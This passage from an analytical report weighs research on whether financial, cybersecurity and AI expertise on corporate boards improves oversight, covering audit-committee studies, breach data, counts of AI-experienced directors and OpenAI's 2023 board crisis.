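But companies that appoint accountants may already have been careful about their financial reporting. Rich (2009), in *Audit committee accounting expertise and changes in financial reporting quality*, studied 1,590 appointments from 2003 to 2005. Reporting quality didn't improve overall after an accounting expert joined, though it improved more at well-governed companies than at badly governed ones.

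Rich's result fits the share-price study, in which experts also seemed to help good boards most. By contrast, Carcello's team found that having either an accounting expert or good governance was associated with less manipulation, but having both was associated with no further reduction. The three studies don't flatly contradict each other, because they used different outcomes and measures of governance, but it's still unclear whether an expert would help a company with a weak board.

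### Expertise and status

An expert who finds a problem still has to confront the chief executive about it. Badolato, Donelson and Ege (2013), in *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management*, tested whether experts need status to do this. They used 29,074 company-years (one company observed for one year) from 2001 to 2008. Their main outcome was an accounting irregularity, identified from settled lawsuits over the accounts and from government actions alleging intentional misconduct. About 2.8% of company-years had one.

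They measured status by seats on public company boards, seats on private company boards and degrees from elite universities. They then compared the audit committee's average on each measure with the average for the chief executive and finance chief. A committee counted as having high relative status only if this gap was above the median on all three measures.

The share of experts on a committee had no significant relation to irregularities by itself, but expertise combined with high status was associated with fewer of them. Badolato and colleagues estimate that high-status committees were 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points less likely to preside over an irregularity, or 18% to 46% of the base rate. As a check, they ran the same test on honest accounting errors, where nobody has to confront a manager, and found no such effect.

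The lower estimate applies only to a committee made up entirely of experts. It adds a 2.1-point rise for high status alone to a 2.6-point fall for status combined with expertise. The researchers measured expertise as the share of members who are experts, so counting the full 2.6-point fall assumes a share of 100%. In their sample, the average share was between 49% and 60%. At 55%, the result is 2.1 − 0.55 × 2.6, or a rise of about 0.7 points. This calculation is rough because the underlying model isn't linear, but it suggests that status helps mainly on committees where nearly everyone is an expert.

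The combined effect came from people who had supervised financial reporting, such as former chief executives. Accounting and finance backgrounds showed no significant effect, even with high status. The experts who seemed to deter misconduct therefore qualified only because the SEC had widened its definition of a financial expert. Former accountants tended to lower a committee's status, and average status fell between 2001 and 2008 as the share of experts rose. The researchers conclude that pressure to appoint experts may have left some committees less able to deter manipulation.

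This measure of status is based on elite degrees and directorships, so it is another résumé proxy. It can't distinguish a director who stands up to the chief executive from one who merely belongs to the same circles. Neither the Stanford dean nor the former British cabinet minister on Enron's audit committee stopped Fastow.

Pay can also change what an expert does. Lee (2026), in *When Expertise Isn't Enough*, summarises a study of how many employees at US listed companies from 2004 to 2021 reported financial misconduct internally and then complained to a federal agency, alleging retaliation. Such complaints suggest that the internal channel had failed. Financial expertise on the audit committee was associated with fewer complaints when members received little of their pay in shares or options, but with more complaints when they received a lot of it that way.

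Lee attributes this to overconfidence, which equity pay may trigger in experts. The effect was strongest on committees with less experience and more non-accounting experts, and where members owned more shares. A simpler explanation is that directors with a large stake in the share price don't want to hear about misconduct, and that expertise helps them explain it away. The study had no data on what directors were thinking, so it can't settle which explanation is right. In both cases, a résumé doesn't reveal the problem, because it doesn't show how the director will be paid in the new post.

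### Accounting experts after the Act

By 2006 companies had adjusted to the Act, and auditors were testing internal controls at all but the smallest listed companies. Szerwo used 24,163 company-years from 2006 to 2014 to examine whether accounting experts still had an advantage in these conditions. He judged this by restatements so serious that investors could no longer rely on the original accounts, the quality of accruals, and material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in the checks that should catch errors.

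Companies whose audit committees had a larger share of financial experts of any kind had better accruals and fewer material weaknesses, but no fewer restatements. Accounting experts did no better than the other experts on any of the three measures. Szerwo then narrowed the group to former partners of audit firms, who had spent their careers checking other companies' accounts. They had no detectable advantage either, though it is hard to think of a stronger credential for the job.

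Szerwo linked one group of experts to better results on all three criteria: former audit partners who had first joined the audit committee of any US listed company before 2002. Adding one of them to a four-person committee cut the predicted rate of serious restatements from 2.1% to 1.2%, and that of material weaknesses from 2.4% to 1.4%. Former partners who had started later had no significant link to any of the three.

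This could be a fluke, since Szerwo compared six groups on three outcomes. Two of the three results for the early partners would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. But all three are in the same direction, and the early partners differed significantly from the late ones.

If the difference is real, it may lie in the partners themselves. Szerwo found that audit partners first appointed before the Act were also associated with better accounts at companies that appointed them after it. This is evidence against the explanation that boards wanted scrutiny before the Act and someone who obviously qualified afterwards. Boards may have picked the best candidates first and then had to choose weaker ones as demand grew. The early partners may also have done better because they had several more years of experience on audit committees.

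### Competing explanations

The case for a narrower definition rests mostly on older evidence. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, investors welcomed only accounting experts, and in 2003 the companies that had them showed fewer signs of manipulation. If the definition's breadth were still the main problem, former auditors should have outperformed former chief executives after 2006, but Szerwo found that they didn't. Badolato and colleagues found a deterrent effect only for supervisory experts, whom a narrower rule would exclude. A narrower definition would make it clearer which directors know accounting, but there is little reason to expect it to improve companies' accounts.

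The idea that experts need power to be effective has more support. It fits the finding on status and the two studies in which experts helped most on well-governed boards. Enron fits it only in part, because its directors had the formal power to stop Fastow and, by most standards, had status, but were not in the habit of using either. They recalled only two votes with any dissent over many years, and the board had no practice of meeting without management. None of the large studies directly measured such habits.

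Range restriction could be hiding a benefit of the formal designation, because nearly every company has an expert. It is a weaker explanation for Szerwo's results on accountants. About 83% of his company-years had at least one accounting expert, so the spread was roughly three-quarters of what an even split would give. Correcting for that would raise a correlation of 0.05 to only 0.067. He also measured the share of experts on each committee, which varies more than whether a committee has one at all.

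The rarity of serious failures is a bigger problem. Szerwo's sample contained only 666 serious restatements. His estimate for all former audit partners implies, at 95% confidence, that adding one partner to a four-person committee could change the odds of a restatement by anything from a 27% decrease to an 18% increase. A decrease of a quarter would be useful, so finding "no detectable advantage" doesn't rule out a worthwhile one.

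Selection can bias the results in either direction. Large, complicated companies have more irregularities and attract more experts, which can make experts look less effective than they are. In the raw data of Badolato and colleagues, company-years with irregularities had a higher share of financial experts than those without. When members left or joined a committee, expertise also rose more at companies whose accounts already looked risky. But reputable directors may prefer companies with clean books, which would make experts look more effective than they are. The researchers adjust for size, debt, profitability and many other factors, but not for those they can't observe.

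### The Act as a natural experiment

Selection is less of a concern when the law forces companies to change their committees. Kim and colleagues compared companies that had to change their audit committees with similar ones that already complied. They subtracted the change in the second group from the change in the first. This method, called difference-in-differences, should cancel out anything that affected both groups equally, such as the Act's rules on internal controls.

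Researchers studied three audit committee reforms together: a financial expert, at least three members, and full independence from the company. Restatements fell more at companies that had to change than at those that didn't. Audit fees rose more at some of the affected companies, but the fall in restatements was largely unrelated to higher fees or to the hiring of specialist auditors. The researchers conclude that better committees caught or deterred misstatements themselves.

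The evidence for the expert requirement alone is weak. Only 26 companies in the final sample had lacked an expert. They restated 31% of their annual accounts for 2001 to 2003 and 24% for 2004 to 2006, while the rate at matched companies fell from 19% to 18%. The rate therefore fell by six percentage points more at the companies that had lacked an expert. But 26 companies produce at most 78 sets of annual accounts in three years, so the improvement amounts to five or six fewer restatements, and it wasn't statistically significant.

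The affected companies also started with an unusually high rate of restatements, which would probably have fallen somewhat even without the reforms. Of the 108 companies that had to make changes, 38 fell short on more than one requirement, so they often added other members or made the committee more independent at the same time as they added an expert. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the reforms as a whole than for the expert alone.

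## Cybersecurity experts on company boards

Almost every US audit committee now has a financial expert, which makes it hard to learn how a committee would do without one. Cybersecurity experts are much less common on boards. Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026) checked the disclosures of 1,000 randomly chosen listed companies for *Inexpert Supervision*. All the companies reported a financial expert, but only 14.7% reported a director with cybersecurity or related skills.

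Cybersecurity is a better comparison for AI than accounting is. Knowledge of it goes out of date quickly, boards are still working out what good oversight looks like, and directors hear about the risk mainly from the executive they are supposed to oversee.

### The rule the SEC dropped

In March 2022 the SEC proposed Item 407(j), which would have made listed companies name any director with cybersecurity expertise and describe that expertise. It was milder than Section 407, because a company with no such director wouldn't have had to explain why. The SEC didn't define expertise, but it listed signs for companies to consider, which Digital Directors Network's *Petition for Rulemaking on the SEC Rule titled Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025) reproduces:

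- work in the field, for example as an information security officer, security auditor, security engineer or incident response manager
- a degree or certificate in cybersecurity
- knowledge, skills or other background in areas such as risk management, security operations or incident handling

Jobs, degrees and certificates are résumé proxies for competence. Knowledge and skills are closer to competence itself, but the SEC's proposal left each company to decide whether its own directors had them. The proposal also stated that being identified as a cybersecurity expert would not add to a director's legal duties or liability. Fear of added duties or liability may have made some boards reluctant to name financial experts.

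In the online appendix to their study, Lowry and colleagues counted 191 comment letters on the SEC's cybersecurity proposals. Of the 83 that discussed directors' expertise, 27 were in favour and 48 against. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, wanted boards to have such expertise, and the Council of Institutional Investors thought the information would help shareholders vote. The SANS Institute, which sells security training and certificates, was also in favour.

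The New York Stock Exchange warned that a disclosure rule would work like a mandate, because investors would take the absence of an expert as a lack of concern about cybersecurity. It doubted that there were enough suitable people for the nearly 9,000 companies that file with the SEC, and expected smaller companies to lose out in competing for them. PPG Industries, a paint manufacturer, argued that companies need their experts in management more than on the board. Deloitte pointed out that a board of limited size can't include a specialist for every major risk.

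In July 2023 the SEC adopted the rest of its cybersecurity rules by three votes to two, without Item 407(j). The SEC said that managers do most of the work of designing and running security, and that directors with broad skills in risk and strategy often oversee them effectively (Governance Intelligence, *SEC adopts cyber-security rules without director expertise element*, 2023). The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) had told the SEC that an expert cannot make up for poor oversight processes. That is surely right, but it leaves open whether good processes work without an expert.

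In July 2025 Digital Directors Network, which trains and certifies people for board seats, asked the SEC to restore the proposal unchanged. Nine other organisations, most of them from the security business, joined the request. Digital Directors Network called directors' expertise "proven to reduce cybersecurity risk", said the opposing arguments lacked evidence, and added that hackers would oppose the proposal too. But the research it quoted at length came from one team, Lowry and colleagues, who had no data on breaches.

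The petition also relies on Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a precedent and credits the Act with bringing financial expertise into every boardroom for the first time. That overstates the change, because few of the large companies Kim and colleagues studied gained their first financial expert after the Act.

### The same procedures with less substance

Lowry and colleagues conducted 41 interviews, averaging 50 minutes, with 38 people: 20 directors, 11 executives in charge of security and 7 consultants who advise boards. Five of the directors were cybersecurity experts. In three cases, the researchers interviewed both a director and the security chief who reported to that director, so they heard about the same board from both sides.

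Expert and non-expert directors followed much the same procedures. They received regular reports from the chief information security officer, read outside consultants' reviews, took training and asked questions. But most of the experts said non-experts' questions were superficial, such as how the company was doing, or prompted by the news, such as whether the latest attack could happen there.

Some non-experts took their questions from lists published by professional bodies. NACD's *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* (2026) still includes ten questions about what boards disclose. A list can supply the first question, but one consultant told the researchers that the follow-up questions matter more, and those depend on what the CISO has just said. An expert director described briefings where everyone nods and thanks the CISO but nobody has understood them.

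Non-expert directors also depended on the CISO to tell them how to check the CISO's work. CISOs taught boards the basics of security, explained what a good programme looks like and advised on how advanced the company's defences should be. One took an article called "The Top 10 Questions Boards Should Ask CISOs", wrote out the answers and gave them to the directors before they could ask. Lowry and colleagues call this circular governance, because the person under review sets the terms of the review.

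CISOs have reasons to make things look better than they are. One recalled that a former boss had always wanted the department's performance painted "in the best possible light" for the board. In a survey of 33 other CISOs, the median guess was that 40% of CISOs filter their reports to make themselves or their superiors look good. This is weak evidence, since only 2% of the people invited to the survey replied and they were guessing about colleagues.

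The three groups of interviewees saw these problems very differently. The table gives the number who answered yes.

| Question | Non-expert directors | Expert directors | Executives and consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does expertise substantially affect directors' questions? | 3 of 13 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 13 |
| Is filtering by CISOs a concern? | 4 of 12 | 4 of 5 | 12 of 16 |
| Does effective oversight need expertise? | 5 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 12 of 16 |

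(For non-experts on filtering, the published percentages imply 5 of 13 instead. The difference doesn't matter much.)

Most non-experts did not notice a gap that nearly everyone else described. One director invited the company's CISO to sit in on the interview. When asked whether an expert on the board would improve oversight, the director replied, "I don't see how it would". The CISO disagreed, saying an expert would make oversight deeper and more structured.

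Earlier researchers mostly treated symbolic oversight as a show that boards put on for outsiders. Lowry and colleagues found directors who believed their symbolic oversight was real. In *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they describe directors whose inexperience limits their good-faith efforts. If they are right, the threat of a lawsuit won't help much, because these directors already think they are doing the job. Enron's directors, by contrast, had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it.

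### The generalists' case

The non-expert directors had serious arguments against appointing a cybersecurity expert. One said directors are "in the judgment business", not the expertise business. Several thought a former CISO might add little to the rest of a board's work, and some worried that the other directors would leave security to the expert. Most said they could hire consultants instead.

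The argument about consultants is the weakest of these, because a director who can't assess a CISO's report will also struggle to assess a consultant's. A better argument is that expertise goes out of date, and a job title on a résumé doesn't show whether its holder has kept up. One non-expert observed that someone who was an expert five years ago might not be one today. A director quoted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, who described himself as the technology and security specialist on several boards, admitted that he had trouble keeping up with both AI and security.

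### An expert who changed a programme

The best example of what an expert can do is a director, also a serving chief information officer, who suggested an independent review of her company's security. When the other directors asked what she was worried about, she answered that she couldn't know without a review. The review went ahead, and the company adopted a model for measuring how advanced its defences were and a plan for improving them. The company's chief information security officer doubted that the model would have existed without her and was certain that the outside review wouldn't have happened. He or she called the director's suggestion a "kick in the ass" that did the team good.

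Any director could have asked for an outside review, and she said she wanted one because she didn't know enough. But the CISO thought the other directors would have settled for a general presentation and an assurance that someone was in charge. Her background seems to have given her the interest to go further and an idea of what to do with the results.

A second case, from the appendix to Lowry and colleagues, seems to have depended more on technical knowledge. Another expert director questioned a CISO and realised that the CISO concentrated on keeping attackers out, when current practice is to assume that some have already got in. The company replaced the CISO. The director doubted that the rest of the board would have seen the need, though this is the director's own account.

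A non-expert director at a third company tried just as hard, meeting the chief information officer and the CISO every two months to go through security issues in depth, but found it overwhelming. The chief information officer regarded the meetings as three or four hours of training for the director. That training may help later, but in the meantime the meetings took up the security team's time and provided no oversight.

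### How far to trust the interviews

The researchers found participants by snowball sampling, in which each person interviewed suggests others. This is practical for reaching company directors, who rarely answer strangers, but it tends to select people who know each other and perhaps think alike. Directors partly assessed their own expertise, although the researchers also checked that each expert had been directly responsible for security during their career. The study included only five experts, and its evidence about board meetings comes from what people said afterwards.

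A bigger problem is that the main judges of experts' value were experts themselves. Expert directors benefit if boards believe they need experts, and according to Digital Directors Network, many CISOs are preparing for board seats. Lowry and colleagues concede that self-serving answers are possible and perhaps likely. Non-experts are open to the opposite bias, since they have a reason to think they are good enough.

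Some of the testimony is more convincing because it went against the speaker's interest. CISOs gain nothing by admitting that CISOs mislead boards, and an expert director makes their own presentations harder. The interviews are therefore decent evidence that expertise changes what happens in board meetings, but they are not evidence that it prevents breaches, because the study has no data on breaches.

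### What breach records show

The largest statistical study, Frank's doctoral dissertation at Drexel University, suggests the opposite. *Board technology expertise and data breaches* analysed 70,606 company-years from 2004 to 2021, with 1,080 confirmed breaches. It examined technology and cybersecurity committees, and directors with backgrounds in technology, cybersecurity, consulting or the Big Four accounting firms. Most of these were associated with more breaches in an ordinary comparison across companies.

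Frank suspects reverse causation. When the analysis controlled for permanent differences between companies, cybersecurity committees were associated with fewer breaches, as one would expect if vulnerable companies set up such committees and the committees then helped. But this finding concerns committees, which may have no cybersecurity expert on them.

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, the more optimistic study, covers 22,106 company-years from 2010 to 2021 and 428 breaches. It measures expertise by the share of directors with a degree or certificate related to information technology (IT). Companies with a larger share of these directors had fewer phishing attacks, break-ins through misconfigured systems, and cases of unauthorised access. They also lost fewer records. But they did not have significantly fewer breaches overall or significantly less malware, and the total cost of their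 breaches was no lower.

To account for selection, the researchers used differences between US states in the supply of IT-educated directors. A company in a state with many such directors is more likely to appoint one, whatever its own security problems. The researchers multiplied the number of IT-educated directors in a state by an indicator for whether the state had a law requiring companies to disclose data breaches. They used the result to help predict which companies would appoint an IT-educated director. The three results still held after the researchers added a correction for selection to the main analysis.

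This approach works only if the local supply of IT-educated directors and the disclosure laws affect recorded breaches solely through board appointments, which is doubtful. A law that requires companies to disclose breaches could by itself change the number recorded. States with many IT-educated directors probably also have many technology companies, which may attract different attackers.

The measure of expertise is worse. The researchers searched directors' qualifications for keywords, including "Microsoft Office User Specialist" and "Certified Economic Developer". A former CISO with a history degree and no certificates would count as a non-expert. Judging by the study's averages, this crude résumé proxy found an expert director in only about 110 of the 22,106 company-years, or 0.5%.

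With so few, the results rest on almost nothing. The averages per company-year are 0.003 phishing attacks, 0.002 misconfiguration attacks and 0.004 cases of unauthorised access, or 0.009 in all. If IT-educated directors made no difference whatever, 110 company-years would produce about

110 × 0.009 ≈ 1 attack.

The study's simplest estimates look very much like the result of counting no attacks at companies with an IT-educated director. An average board has about 8.5 members, so one such director is a share of 0.118. Multiplying that share by the estimated effects gives reductions of 0.0033, 0.0022 and 0.0042, which would eliminate all three kinds of attack. It is implausible that one director's computing degree has that effect. Chance is a likelier explanation, since when one attack is expected, the probability of seeing none is e⁻¹, or about 37%. The low p-values don't change this, because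 standard tests are unreliable with so few events.

The finding that breaches were milder has a similar weakness. The researchers recorded zero lost records for every company-year without a breach, so the measure can't distinguish milder breaches from fewer breaches.

### Why the studies disagree

The obvious explanation is that Frank's simple comparison includes companies that hired experts because they were in danger, while the state-supply design removes their influence. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* gives some support for the first half of this explanation. It also links breaches to later increases in IT-educated directors, although the estimate is tiny, at roughly one extra director per thousand breaches. Companies with earlier breaches also tended to have more later, so a company that appoints an expert after a breach may continue to have more breaches than its peers even if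 the expert is good.

The state-supply study's design can't be the reason its results differ from Frank's, because it found nearly the same three effects in an ordinary regression, before any correction for selection. The choice of outcome explains more of the difference. For total breaches, the state-supply study's estimates were slightly positive, like Frank's, but far from significant. The favourable results appeared when the researchers split the breaches by type.

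The studies also counted different directors as experts. Frank included directors with several kinds of professional background, while the other study looked only at qualifications. Company size may matter as well. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, a study of Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018, linked chief executives' IT experience and boards' ties to technology companies to fewer breaches, and the link was stronger at larger companies. A sample with more small companies could therefore show less benefit.

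Both studies can count only breaches that someone discovered and reported. Suppose a company suffers ten intrusions and notices four. It then appoints an expert who reduces intrusions to eight and improves detection so that the company notices six. The company is safer, but its recorded breaches have risen by half. An overseer who is good at noticing problems can therefore look worse on this measure than one who notices none.

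A better test would follow companies that appointed an expert for reasons unrelated to their own security. *Widely publicized events and the demand for director skills* reports a change that may be a place to find them. After the breaches at Target and Equifax, other companies changed their preferences for directors with IT skills, although their own risks had not changed. Researchers could compare companies that recruited such a director with similar ones that tried and failed, and count the weaknesses that outside testers find in their systems instead of relying on what the companies disclose.

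## AI experience on corporate boards and at AI developers

Companies now claim AI experience for their directors much as they claim financial or cybersecurity expertise, but those who count such directors disagree on what qualifies. Henderson and Smith (2026), in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, found that 37% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, cited AI experience for at least one director. Morgan Stanley's *Governance and AI Adoption* (2026) put the share at 68%, using June data from ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) gave a 2025 figure of 2.7%, which is a share of directors rather than companies.

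### Why the counts differ

Most of the gap between 37% and 2.7% comes from the unit counted. Henderson and Smith, who work at the accounting firm EY, also report that companies cited AI experience for 5% of directors. A typical S&P 500 board has about 11 members, so it has 11 chances to include one of them. If a share p of directors have AI experience and they are scattered at random, the share of boards with at least one is

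1 − (1 − p)^11.

If 5% of directors had AI experience and were spread randomly across boards, 43% of boards would have at least one such director. The actual share is a little lower, at 37%, probably because these directors cluster on some boards. With the Conference Board's figure of 2.7% of directors, the expected share is 26%. Only the difference between 5% and 2.7% of directors therefore needs another explanation.

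The difference in years may be enough to explain the gap. The Conference Board's figure was 1.5% in 2021 and EY's was 1% in 2022, so EY doesn't seem to have counted more generously at the start. Disclosure was also growing fast. *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (Niemann, 2025) reported that the share of Fortune 100 companies mentioning AI in their directors' qualifications rose from 26% to 44% in one year. But neither EY nor the Conference Board defines AI experience, so they may also have counted different things.

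The gap between 37% and 68% must come mainly from different definitions of AI experience, because both figures are for S&P 500 companies in 2026. ISS counts directors as having AI experience if company disclosures show prior experience in AI, machine learning "or a related topic". By that definition, 17% of non-executive directors qualify, more than three times the share EY found among all directors. Excluding executives can't explain much of that difference. Of the directors ISS counts, 69% have been chief executives and only 13% have been chief technology officers.

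*AI in Focus in 2025* (Rizak and Lomax, 2025) defined AI experience as a job at a company in AI "or relevant industry", a seat on such a company's board, or a certificate in AI. Corporate Compliance Insights (2025) reported that companies had cited experience ranging from running a business with AI growth plans to completing a certification in AI ethics. *Enhancing AI Governance*, an MSCI Institute paper by Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood, used a much stricter definition. It required professional experience directly related to AI or an advanced qualification in it, and excluded anyone whose only experience was sitting on a board.

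| Count | Companies covered | What qualifies | Share of companies | Share of directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, from ISS data | S&P 500, June 2026 | Experience in AI or a related topic | 68% | 17% of non-executives |
| Henderson and Smith | S&P 500, 2026 | AI experience cited, undefined | 37% | 5% |
| Tufford and colleagues | 1,120 companies in developed markets, mid-2025 | Direct professional or advanced academic experience | 25% | 2% |
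| Rizak and Lomax | S&P 500, 2024 | Relevant job, board seat or certificate | 20% | Not given |
| The Conference Board | S&P 500, 2025 | AI expertise disclosed, undefined | Not given | 2.7% |

Oddly, the strict definition in this table produces a higher share of companies than the loose one from Rizak and Lomax. The years and companies differ, but how people apply a definition may matter as much as its wording. ISS's figures are also hard to reconcile. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) used January data on 3,048 US companies and found 128 companies with two or more AI-skilled directors in the five leading sectors. In the June data, about 120 companies in the S&P 500 alone had three or more. Either disclosure jumped during the spring, when most companies publish their proxy statements (the documents sent to shareholders before the annual meeting), or ISS applied a different test to each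 dataset.

MSCI's *GPT-4, Write a Blog Post About Director Skills and AI* (2024) offers the clearest comparison, because it applied several definitions of AI experience to the same 24,035 directors. One in five companies had a director with direct expertise in developing or applying AI. Half had a director with a background that would help in understanding AI, such as data science, or its risks, such as privacy law. Technology companies tied for the lowest share of boards with a background relevant to AI's risks, a weakness that a count restricted to machine learning would miss.

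### New directors or new labels

Some of the growth comes from companies rewriting the biographies of existing directors. Niemann found that most Fortune 100 companies that added AI experience to directors' biographies did so for people already on the board. In the ISS data, 62% of directors with AI skills had joined their boards in 2022 or earlier, almost the same as the 63% for all non-executives. Some of them surely learned about AI in the meantime, and a few had known about it for decades. But companies also have a reason to credit directors with AI skills. Ervine (2025) reported in *New AI & Vesting Factors in ISS Governance QualityScore* that the governance score ISS sells to investors now includes a factor for how many directors have them.

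Tufford and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using each person's latest biography for the whole period. The share of boards with an AI expert still rose from 15% in December 2021 to 25% in June 2025, which suggests that boards did recruit some AI experts. These figures may slightly overstate the rise, because directors who left early have older biographies, written when there was less reason to mention AI.

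The check on the method is weaker than it looks. Three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 read each biography and voted, and the result matched a manual review of 254 biographies 97% of the time. But only about 2% of directors are experts, so a program that answered "no" every time would have scored about as well. The important measure is how many of the five or so experts in that sample GPT-5 found, which the overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

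All these counts depend on what companies choose to publish. Wenger, in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, compared three proxy statements from 2025. Lockheed Martin, the defence manufacturer, identified directors with AI expertise, but Meta, which develops its own AI models, disclosed no director skills. A count based on skills tables would rank Lockheed above Meta regardless of what their directors knew. Marchis-Mouren and Jones, in *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*, warn that these tables are self-reported and often reflect a company's priorities as much as verified ability.

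Even a careful count can mislead when others repeat it. Niemann's 44% includes companies that only wanted a director with AI expertise. *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends* (Morrison, 2025) puts the share that had one at 35%. In April 2026, *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (Axios, 2026) cited a "recent" finding that 13% of S&P 500 companies had a director with AI expertise. That matches a figure in Nikitas's *AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar* that seems to predate the 20% Rizak and Lomax found for 2024.

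### Should a board appoint an AI expert?

The best argument for appointing an AI expert to a board is that at least one director has to be able to judge management's answers. Boards could train their existing directors instead, but Tufford and colleagues note that this may be too slow to keep up with AI. Most investors interviewed for EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI* were more interested in how the whole board was learning about AI than in whether it had an expert. A few said that expertise should be proportionate to how much a company is betting on AI.

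In *Board Oversight of AI*, Gesser, Juergens and colleagues at Debevoise & Plimpton, a law firm that advises companies, set out the case against appointing an AI expert to the board. They think few people have both deep AI expertise and the qualities of a good director, and very few companies depend on AI enough to need such a director. The other directors may defer to the expert and stop learning about AI themselves. Experts may also own shares in AI companies or have business ties to suppliers. The lawyers add that none of this should deter a company from appointing a good candidate.

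MSCI found in 2024 that people with direct AI expertise were less likely to be overcommitted than any other group it examined. If boards were competing fiercely for a few experts, those experts should be sitting on too many boards. The finding weakens the objection that AI experts are too scarce for boards to recruit, and many boards may not have tried very hard to find them.

A more serious risk is that other directors may defer to the AI expert, a worry that non-expert directors also raised about cybersecurity. But a board without an expert also defers, usually to management. Appointing two experts would let one challenge the other. Conflicts of interest are the hardest problem to solve, because AI knowledge goes out of date quickly and the people who keep theirs current tend to work in the industry. A board will struggle to find a candidate who is independent and has recent experience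 training models.

Gesser and colleagues point out that boards can rely on executives and outside advisers instead of their own AI experience. Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, protects directors from being sued if they rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care. But this protection doesn't help directors notice wrong advice, such as the advice Enron's directors took from the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen.

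### Building expertise into the board

Tufford and colleagues take a middle position, which is that an expert helps only if the board is set up to use one. They ask five yes-or-no questions about each director, and a single "no" is enough to fail:

- Does the director have expertise in the subject?
- Is the director independent of management and of other special interests, such as a controlling shareholder?
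- Does the director own at least $150,000 of the company's shares, or does the company have a share-ownership policy for directors?
- Does the director sit on fewer than four boards?
- Does the director lead the board or belong to one of its main committees?

While 25% of boards had at least one AI expert, only 14% had a director who passed all five questions. Experts most often failed the last question, which the researchers call empowerment. Martha Pollack, an IBM director and computer scientist who once edited a leading AI journal, passed all five.

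The idea is sound, and it fits the earlier evidence that financial experts need status to be effective. Tufford and colleagues also cite research that found less misconduct at companies whose lead independent director combined expertise with independence, motivation and enough time. But their tests are also résumé proxies, or close to it. Robert Jaedicke would have easily passed the empowerment test because he chaired Enron's audit committee. The motivation test may even favor the wrong directors, because financial experts with a lot of equity pay were associated with more complaints of retaliation against whistleblowers.

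Some results also look strange. The companies with two or more experts who passed every test include Coca-Cola and the convenience store operator Couche-Tard, but not Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta. Investors who discussed the paper in April 2026 suggested comparing a board's oversight with how heavily the company uses AI, which would help with this. They widely agreed that boards' oversight of AI is still mostly symbolic. Some thought a minimum level of AI knowledge across the whole board might matter more than a single expert.

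### No link yet to incidents or controls

No published study appears to link directors' AI expertise to AI incidents or to how well a company's controls work. The most quoted figure is about profit. According to CFI.co's *Boards and AI* (2026), researchers at MIT found that companies with digital and AI expertise on their boards had a return on equity 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average, while companies without it were 3.8 points below. The expertise may be a result of the profits, and a company can profit from an AI system that harms people.

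The closest evidence on controls comes from ISS, which found that companies with AI-skilled directors in the five leading sectors were more likely to have a formal AI policy. But of the 3,048 companies in its sample, 481 had an AI-skilled director and only 275 had a policy, so at least 206 of the 481 (43%) had such a director but no policy. The correlation could also arise because companies that publish more about AI are more likely to mention both. A published policy is a sign of good controls but not proof of them, because employees may ignore it.

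*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched AI incidents to the financial filings of the companies that supplied or used the systems. For 1,901 incidents, filings were available from both before and after. In half of these cases the company never disclosed the type of risk involved, and in 45% it had disclosed it beforehand. The paper didn't examine who was on the boards, but adding that information would allow a stronger test of whether companies with AI experts on their boards were better at identifying risks in advance.

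Such a test would have to account for boilerplate disclosures. Allmendinger and colleagues note that cybersecurity disclosures became less closely linked to later breaches after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose the risk whether or not they were exposed. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, so counting incidents instead would mean relying largely on what journalists and others notice, and they pay more attention to famous companies.

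### What OpenAI's directors knew in November 2023

OpenAI's board in November 2023 would have scored well on any count of AI experience. Its six members included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a leading machine learning researcher; Sam Altman, the chief executive; and Greg Brockman, the president. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, a former chief technology officer of Facebook; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

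On the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024, Toner said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so it couldn't tell how well they worked. By "the board" she must have meant the outside directors, since the other three directors helped to run the company.

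If Toner's account is right, the board lacked information. An outside director with a doctorate in machine learning would still not have known about a product launch that nobody mentioned. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) describes a case where persistence helped. Altman told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof, whereas Enron's directors never asked for the equivalent forms. She found that the panel had approved only one of the three.

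Sutskever had far more technical knowledge and better access, but he worked for Altman, whom he was supposed to oversee. In a deposition in October 2025, he said he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever, the board's AI expert, had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the outside directors received his concerns in writing.

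Sutskever also testified that the board had rushed Altman's dismissal because it was inexperienced in board matters. Counting directors' AI experience would not reveal that lack of knowledge. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but nearly all of OpenAI's employees, including Sutskever, threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after the crisis, disputed the significance of this in *The Economist*, writing that ChatGPT began as a research project built on a model that had already been available for months. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the crisis to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, and found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. On that account too, the crisis did not result from a lack of technical knowledge.

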